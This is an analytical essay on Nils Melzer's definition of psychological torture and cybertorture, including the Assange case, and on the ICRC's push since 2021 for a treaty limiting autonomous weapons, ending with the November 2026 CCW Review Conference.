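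### Harm that the victim does not feel

Article 1 refers to "pain or suffering", which seems to require a victim who feels it. Melzer argues that mental harm can sometimes be enough even if the victim does not feel it as suffering. He starts with two other treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans medical experiments without consent, whether or not they hurt. The Inter-American torture convention of 1985 goes further and covers methods meant to obliterate a victim's personality or reduce their capacities, even if they cause no pain or anguish.

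He then asks whether mind-altering drugs and procedures that profoundly disrupt the senses or personality can be torture if the victim feels no suffering. When the United States ratified the Convention against Torture, it said that mental suffering meant "prolonged mental harm" from specific causes, including these drugs and procedures. The Committee against Torture, the UN expert body that monitors the treaty, rejected this definition as too narrow but never said whether their use could be torture without suffering.

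Melzer thinks technology makes it more urgent to decide whether mental harm can be torture when the victim feels no suffering. Advances in medicine, drugs and neurotechnology, and in "cybernetics, robotics and artificial intelligence", might let a torturer suppress the experience of pain while still breaking the person. A state could then destroy someone's identity or autonomy and escape the ban on torture by using drugs to erase the memory. He argues that this would defeat the purpose of an absolute prohibition, so "objectively inflicted mental harm alone" can meet the threshold.

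Melzer's appeal to purpose is persuasive, but the Inter-American treaty also weakens his argument. Its drafters expressly included painless methods, while the UN treaty from a year earlier has no such wording. The Inter-American treaty also binds only the states that joined it. Melzer's fallback argument is that deliberately inflicting mental harm would almost always be cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. He mentions AI only as one field in a list and gives no example of an AI system that could have this effect.

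### Six needs, and acts that add up

Melzer argues that psychological torture attacks basic psychological needs directly, whereas physical torture reaches the mind through the body. He sorts psychological methods by the need they attack.

| Need | Typical methods |
|---|---|
| Security | Threats, mock executions, use of phobias |
| Self-determination | Erratic schedules, absurd rules, forced choices that involve victims in their own torture |
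| Dignity and identity | Constant surveillance, sexual humiliation, exposure of intimate details |
| Environmental orientation | Hoods, soundproof cells, constant light or noise below the level of pain |
| Social and emotional rapport | Solitary confinement, bullying by other inmates, betrayal of trust |
| Communal trust | Arbitrary detention, persecution through courts and officials |

In the last and boldest category, Melzer argues that officials can cause severe mental suffering by deliberately removing any prospect of justice, because everyone living under a powerful state depends on its institutions to show restraint. He does not count ordinary judicial mistakes, provided a working complaints system can correct them.

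Torturers seldom use one method alone, so Melzer adds the idea of a "torturous environment", adapted from a 2017 book on psychological torture. This is a combination of practices that together inflict enough suffering to achieve the torturer's purpose, although each might be harmless by itself. Public insults, for example, are normally at most a crime, but they may become part of torture when a state organises them and adds arbitrary detention, constant surveillance, threats and the denial of justice. In 2002 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia likewise held in *Krnojelac* that torture can result from several acts that seem harmless out of context.

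### Torture through a network

Six of the report's 87 paragraphs cover cybertorture. Melzer proposes to explore its "conceivability and basic contours" in "a preliminary manner", and he cites no court decision recognising it.

Melzer first describes technology as an "enabler" of torture. Interrogators receive surveillance data and instructions over networks, and governments circulate recordings of torture to frighten others. Customers pay to watch live child abuse. He also includes the remote control of stun belts and medical implants, although in those cases the signal itself triggers the pain. In all these examples, someone abuses the victim's body, either in person or through a device.

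Melzer's new claim is about technology that inflicts mental suffering without touching the body, through intimidation, harassment, surveillance, public shaming, defamation, and the theft, deletion or manipulation of information. Several of these methods attack the needs listed in his table, especially security and dignity.

Melzer gives several reasons why an online target may be as powerless as a prisoner. People whom a state systematically watches and harasses generally have no effective means of defence or escape. They often do not know who is attacking them, and he compares this to the way a hood or blindfold increases a prisoner's stress. Public exposure can be as traumatic as humiliation in a closed room. Studies of cyberbullying also link harassment in much smaller settings to severe anxiety, isolation and a higher risk of suicide. He concludes that a systematic government campaign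 can "arguably" make someone effectively powerless and cause severe mental suffering.

### An exiled journalist

Suppose a journalist has fled her country and reports from abroad on corruption in its security service. For eight months, hundreds of anonymous accounts send her death threats, some with photographs of her front door. Hackers copy the data on her phone and publish her medical records and private pictures, and state television broadcasts them. Other messages describe what will happen to her sister, who still lives in the country. The journalist stops sleeping, needs hospital treatment and gives up reporting.

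Purpose is the easiest element to establish, because the campaign is meant to silence and punish her. Intention is not much harder, since anyone who organised this would foresee severe distress. Strangers who joined in the insults would be liable only if they knowingly and purposefully contributed to the result. Severity would depend on medical evidence, and a tribunal could consider the threats, the exposure and the eight-month duration together as one torturous environment. The exception for lawful sanctions does not apply because nobody has sentenced her.

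State involvement is hard to prove. The broadcasts show that officials took part in exposing her, but not who sent the threats. A leaked order from the security service would settle that. Without one, her lawyers could argue that officials acquiesced in a campaign they knew about and could have stopped.

The most difficult legal element is powerlessness. The journalist lives in a country with its own police and can change her number and move house, but she cannot take back the photographs or protect her sister. Melzer accepts that serious and immediate threats can make someone powerless. The threats against the sister are probably the strongest part of the case, because the government has physical power over the sister. If it had no such power over anyone the journalist loved, a finding of torture would rest almost entirely on an untested comparison between online exposure and custody.

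If she could not establish this element, she could still argue that the campaign was cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, which does not require powerlessness under Melzer's 2017 analysis. She might also struggle to find a court to hear her case, because she faces the same jurisdiction problem as the families of people killed by drones abroad.

### Objections

The word "torture" may lose its force if it covers online abuse. Melzer tries to prevent this by excluding mere discomfort, saying that insults are not normally torture, and requiring every element of the definition to be present. But he also writes that he can hardly imagine a realistic case of purposefully inflicting severe mental suffering on a powerless person that would fall outside the definition. The requirements of severity and powerlessness therefore have to exclude nearly all the lesser cases, yet he interprets both flexibly.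 A tribunal that wanted to keep the category narrow would need a stricter test of powerlessness than he provides.

Another objection is that a target, unlike a prisoner, can disconnect. Melzer does not discuss this directly, saying only that targets generally lack effective means of escape. Logging off would stop the journalist from reading the threats, but it would not remove the pictures or make her sister safer, and it would end her work, which is what the government wants. A prisoner who can stop the pain by confessing is still a victim of torture. But disconnecting would give real relief to someone who faced only abusive messages, so the objection succeeds in the weaker cases.

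The evidence on suffering is indirect. In one review Melzer cites, of children and young people, victims of cyberbullying were two to three times as likely to harm themselves or attempt suicide. In a European survey he cites, about 5% of bullied teenagers suffered severe emotional damage, while three quarters had moderate symptoms that faded with time. He reasons that a state campaign would be worse, which is plausible because a government can carry out its threats, but adults may cope better than teenagers. The studies show that online harassment can cause severe suffering in some people, but a tribunal would still need evidence about the particular victim.

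The question of attribution is harder to answer. Melzer treats the attacker's anonymity as a reason the victim is powerless, but it also prevents her from proving that a state was responsible. He calls online impunity "almost complete" and suggests no way to trace an attack to a government. He refers readers to his earlier reports for the degree of official involvement the law requires.

### The Assange case

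Melzer applied these ideas to Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, before he published the definition. Assange had lived in Ecuador's embassy in London from 2012 until British police arrested him in April 2019. On 9 May 2019 Melzer visited him in Belmarsh prison with two doctors who specialised in examining victims of ill-treatment. Three weeks later, in a statement reproduced in UNRIC's *UN expert criticizes States for ‘ganging up’ on Wikileaks’ Assange*, he said that Assange showed "all symptoms typical for prolonged exposure to psychological torture".

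Melzer based his conclusion on the combined effect of Assange's confinement in the embassy, surveillance and isolation there, judicial persecution, and years of "public mobbing", in which politicians and others had insulted Assange and even called for his assassination, in the press and online. He held the United States, Britain, Sweden and Ecuador responsible.

The British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, called this "wrong" within hours. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2019), an outlet that strongly supported Assange, Hunt said that Assange had chosen to hide in the embassy and "was always free to leave and face justice". Melzer replied that Assange was as free to leave as "someone sitting on a rubberboat in a sharkpool". Britain had taken the same position in 2016, when a UN working group found that Assange was being arbitrarily detained. A government statement in Scoop's *UK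 disputes UN working group opinion on Julian Assange* said he was "voluntarily avoiding lawful arrest".

In 2020 Melzer turned his reply to Hunt into a legal test. He wrote that a person is in detention if leaving would expose them to serious human rights violations, even if they have a formal right to leave. Whether Assange met that test depends on what he faced outside. Melzer thought he risked extradition to the United States and abuse there, while the British government expected only ordinary court proceedings.

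The United States rejected the idea that public mobbing is torture and called it free speech, according to a second article on the World Socialist Web Site (2019). The objection has some force because private critics are free to insult a public figure, but it is much weaker for threats by officials or state-organised campaigns.

Melzer's formal appeals achieved little. In September 2019 a British minister told Parliament that the reply to Melzer's urgent appeal "has been delayed" (Parallel Parliament, *Julian Assange*, 2019). Melzer told the Human Rights Council that none of the four governments had investigated by February 2020. The Council of Europe later urged Britain to review whether Assange had suffered torture or ill-treatment, but the Home Office avoided the question when a reporter asked for its response (Declassified UK, *UK snubs Council of Europe over Assange inquiry*).

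The medical findings are good evidence that Assange suffered, but we cannot tell from his symptoms which of four governments caused them, or for what purpose. We can also learn little about cybertorture from the case, because online abuse was only one part of it and Assange was physically confined throughout the period Melzer considered most harmful.

### Uptake

The first reactions to the 2020 report were friendly. In the Human Rights Council debate that February, speakers called cyber torture "an emerging area of concern" and wanted national laws to define psychological torture, according to UN Geneva's summary, *Human Rights Council Starts Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on Torture*. In its statement, *43rd session of the Human Rights Council Item 3* (2020), the World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT) asked Melzer whether state campaigns against human rights defenders,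 including online ones, could qualify. It also recalled that Colombia had convicted two security service officials of psychological torture against the human rights defender Claudia Julieta Duque in 2016, before Melzer defined the term.

Governments did little with the report on psychological torture. For his last report, *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (Melzer, 2021), submitted for the Council's 2022 session, Melzer asked all 193 UN member states how they had used his work. Seven replied. Only one called the psychological torture report relevant, mainly for research and raising awareness, while six called his report on domestic violence relevant. Twenty states attended an online follow-up meeting, and two spoke.

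Melzer concluded that 192 states did not appear to regard psychological torture as relevant to them. The figures do not support that, since most of those states had said nothing about any of his reports. He did find almost no evidence of governments changing law or practice in response. Such reports can still have an effect later. He noted that his predecessor's 2011 study of solitary confinement shaped the UN's revised rules for the treatment of prisoners.

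Melzer later applied the concept to interrogation, warning in a co-written article, *The Méndez Principles*, that questioning can become psychological torture without leaving physical traces. His successor, Alice Jill Edwards, also addressed the equipment he had criticised in 2017, and in 2023 she called for a ban on trade in inherently cruel equipment, including body-worn shock devices.

On 3 December 2025 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court issued a policy on cyber-enabled crimes. According to the American Society of International Law, the policy affirms that the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, applies fully to conduct in cyberspace. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* likewise treats the Statute as "technology-neutral", and on that view using a network is no defence to a charge of torture.

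Powerlessness would remain difficult to prove, because the Statute defines torture as a crime against humanity only where the victim is "in the custody or under the control of the accused". Prosecutors would have to persuade judges that control can exist online. The Statute's definition does not require an official's involvement, which would help with attribution. But the torture must form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, so a campaign against one exiled journalist would not be enough. The court also takes only sufficiently grave cases, and the harm that cyber operations cause can be hard to quantify, according to a commentary by the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore on the draft policy.

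## The Red Cross on autonomous weapons and military AI since 2022

In July 2022 Melzer returned to the ICRC, where he had worked from 1999 to 2011, as Director of International Law, Policy and Humanitarian Diplomacy. A year earlier the ICRC had begun asking governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons. This position conflicted with Melzer's 2014 statement to governments that existing law was adequate.

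### Melzer's post and his own statements

The post gave him a seat on the Directorate, the ICRC's executive body. According to the ICRC's page on the Directorate, members serve four-year terms, so his would have ended in mid-2026. By September 2025 the ICRC was already advertising for its "next" director in a vacancy notice, *Director of International Law & Movement Partnerships*, though its website still listed him that November. An ICRC (2026) organisation chart from June shows a post with nearly the same title, but without a name. He has probably left, but these sources don't prove it.

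Little is on record in Melzer's own name about AI, autonomous weapons or cyber operations since 2022. His contributor page on the ICRC's law blog, *Nils Melzer*, lists only a conversation about humanitarian neutrality. The *International Review of the Red Cross* published an *Interview with Nils Melzer* on 19 September 2024. The ICRC issues its papers on autonomous weapons in its own name, and neither its 2025 position paper nor its 2026 working paper credits him as an author. As director for law, he may well have contributed to the position paper, but it may not reflect his own views, since officials often defend policies they would not have written themselves.

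### What the ICRC has asked for since 2021

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons publicly in 2011, and from 2015 it pressed states to agree on limits. The ICRC (2022) acknowledged in its May 2021 position, later reprinted in a journal, that it had until then left open whether those limits should be binding law, policy standards or shared practices. The ICRC was therefore not yet asking for a treaty either when it contradicted Melzer about the Martens Clause in 2014.

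In 2021 it chose binding law. It wants states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all the others it wants limits on:

- **targets**, so that the weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships;
- **duration, area and scale**, including the number of strikes in one operation;
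- **situations of use**, so that armies use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects; and
- **human supervision**, so that a person can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

### Weapons already in use

The ICRC sets out its legal reasoning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025 that it reissued with an executive summary in March 2026. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A sensor detects heat, movement, shape or a signal, and the system strikes if the reading matches a generalised "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of warship.

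A weapon can be autonomous under this definition without using AI. A landmine is a rudimentary example. The definition also covers guns that shoot down incoming missiles at close range, systems that protect tanks against rockets, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit. It does not cover a missile that locks on to a target its operator has already chosen.

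Melzer would have called most of these systems "automated" in 2013, because they work in restricted settings. The ICRC confirms that armed forces still mostly use them that way, against missiles, radars and warships, with no civilians present and a person supervising. Mines are the exception, and their effect on civilians led most states to ban the anti-personnel kind in 1997. The ICRC is worried because armed forces are now investing in swarms, AI targeting and "offensive" loitering munitions, and widening the range of targets. It describes autonomous weapons as "spreading fast" in a campaign paper for governments, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

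### Why a person has to judge, and when

States and armed groups can obey the law only through people, and Additional Protocol I addresses several precautions directly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC argues that a machine may measure and calculate, but a person must determine whether the attack is lawful and answer for that judgement. It therefore objects to saying that weapons make "decisions", since it is the commander who decides to attack by launching the weapon.

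Melzer's discussion of C-RAM, the automatic anti-rocket gun, left open when an attack begins if a weapon picks its target an hour after launch. Lawyers disagree. The ICRC holds that each time the weapon engages a person or object is a separate attack, and that all of these attacks begin when someone activates the weapon, because it needs no further human action. It cites the 1996 protocol on landmines, under which several rules on attacks apply when soldiers lay a mine. This partly answers Bonnie Docherty's 2014 objection about proportionality, since on the ICRC's account a human does weigh proportionality, but has to do so entirely before activation.

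This puts a heavy burden on the commander, who must be able to say at activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. This judgment must cover anything that might trigger a strike, anywhere in the weapon's area and at any time while it is active, including changes the commander could reasonably foresee.

Suppose a commander releases loitering munitions against tanks crossing an empty desert. The munitions search a few square kilometres for thirty minutes, surveillance shows no civilians there, and an operator can call them off. The commander can judge beforehand whether the strikes would be lawful, because a tank will still be a military objective in half an hour and the expected civilian harm stays close to zero. If the enemy is instead moving soldiers through a town in requisitioned utility trucks, and the munitions search for trucks all day, that judgement is no longer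 possible. A truck is a military objective only while it serves the enemy's operations, and a family fleeing the town may be driving the same model. The number of bystanders and the military value of destroying any one truck also change by the hour. Nobody could know in the morning that every strike that might follow would be lawful, and the ICRC would call this an indiscriminate attack.

Proportionality is a further difficulty, because the commander has to weigh civilian harm against a "concrete and direct" military advantage. Some states measure that advantage over an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as munitions sent against radars in an assault on an enemy's air defences. Otherwise, it holds that each possible strike has to be justified by its own advantage.

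A commander also cannot use the machine's speed as an excuse for failing to stop it. If another weapon would let a person intervene or warn civilians, and so reduce the harm, the duty of precaution may require the commander to use it. This matters less for C-RAM than for an attack drone, since a slower weapon is unlikely to stop a mortar round.

### The two proposed bans

The ban on unpredictable weapons mostly restates existing law as the ICRC reads it. The law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, and using a weapon whose output nobody can predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC is especially doubtful about systems that keep learning after activation, and about complex swarms whose behaviour users can forecast only as a range of probabilities.

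The ban on targeting people goes further. People can gain or lose protection within seconds, and the signs are ambiguous. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk. Sensors may not reliably distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to raise it. The ICRC adds that large swarms unable to recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors, which could breach the ban on denying quarter.

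From this it concludes that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that every use would be illegal today. A machine that recognised surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers might satisfy the existing rules, but the proposed treaty would still prohibit it. The history of landmines best supports the ICRC's position. States tried restrictions in 1980 and stricter ones in 1996, and most of them then gave up on restricting anti-personnel mines and banned them.

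### AI that recommends targets

Decision-support systems analyse intelligence and may suggest whom or what to attack, but a person gives the order. The ICRC does not count them as autonomous weapons, and its position paper does not cover them. These systems are already important in war. Sari, a legal scholar at the University of Exeter, cites Israel's AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and the use of AI in Ukraine for work ranging from intelligence analysis to engaging targets (2026).

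The ICRC's view of these tools is more permissive. *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making: supporting humans, not replacing them* (2024), a post on its law blog, discusses what the tools could contribute and what risks they carry, and proposes constraints on how armies design and use them. In its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, the ICRC starts from existing humanitarian law and would add legal, policy or operational measures where necessary. Melzer took a similar approach to autonomous weapons in 2014.

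Yet the ICRC's argument about human judgement also applies here. An officer who approves a long list of recommended targets without time to check them has little more control than the C-RAM supervisor in Melzer's 2013 study. Melzer's objection to signature strikes also applies to people whom software selects because they resemble fighters. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would leave these cases to the existing rules.

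### Where Melzer and the ICRC differ

Melzer said in 2014 that autonomous weapons are not inherently illegal. The ICRC agrees, since it would allow most of those now in use. Both hold that humanitarian law already applies to such weapons and prohibits some of them.

Melzer and the ICRC differ over whether this is enough. The ICRC says existing law "does not hold all the answers". It thinks a rigorous weapons review should already lead a state to many of the limits the ICRC proposes, but that reviews cannot replace agreed rules, because states disagree about what the existing rules require. Two governments could examine the same weapon in good faith and reach opposite results. Melzer proposes shared guidance for reviewers, but this could not bind a government that reads the law more loosely.

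Melzer had been stricter than the ICRC on one point. In 2013 he objected to autonomous drones even in an attack on a military formation in the desert. The ICRC's distinction between targeting people and targeting objects does not rule out a strike on the formation's tanks, even though their crews could surrender.

Taking the job in 2022 is not evidence that Melzer changed his mind. Any change would also have been smaller than the word "adequate" suggests, because in 2013 he had already recommended work towards a treaty or a code of conduct.

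### The draft text of 2026

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called for a treaty by 2026, according to Swissinfo's *‘We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons’*. A group of government experts under the CCW took on the work, with a three-year mandate that ended in 2026. Progress was slow, and Reaching Critical Will complained in late 2025 that some states had prevented real debate at past CCW meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or by keeping observers out.

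The two leaders renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". They called the CCW's Review Conference in November the "clearest path available" to treaty negotiations.

By then the experts had a draft, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes its main elements. The draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It also calls for specific measures to secure human judgement and control, and for testing in realistic and varied conditions.

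The draft lacked two of the ICRC's limits. It did not ban targeting people, and the negotiators had removed a clause, present in the December 2025 version, that limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC proposed wording for both limits and warned that without them the text might "merely restate" existing law. It still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027. The experts held their last session under the mandate in September. Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that the November conference would then consider what could form the basis of a future instrument.

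### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to block the mandate because the CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus.

The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. On the narrow legal point, Melzer's position in 2014 was closer to Russia's than to the ICRC's, though the ICRC also finds strict limits in existing law. Opponents of a treaty can also argue that it may do little if the strongest armies stay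 outside it, and the ICRC concedes that military powers' reluctance to disarm first has hampered the elimination of anti-personnel mines.

Supporters replied that states did not write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The ICRC argues for acting early because, it says, bans work best before armies own a weapon, as with blinding lasers. This argument is stronger for weapons that target people than for weapons that attack objects, because many armies already have the second kind.

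The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, and openness to negotiating is a weaker commitment.

As a compromise, the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate diluted. Three days later the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (Spoljaric, 2026). The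 experts can now return to the two limits missing from the draft, but if the CCW still decides by consensus in 2028, the states that blocked a treaty mandate will also be able to block a binding protocol.
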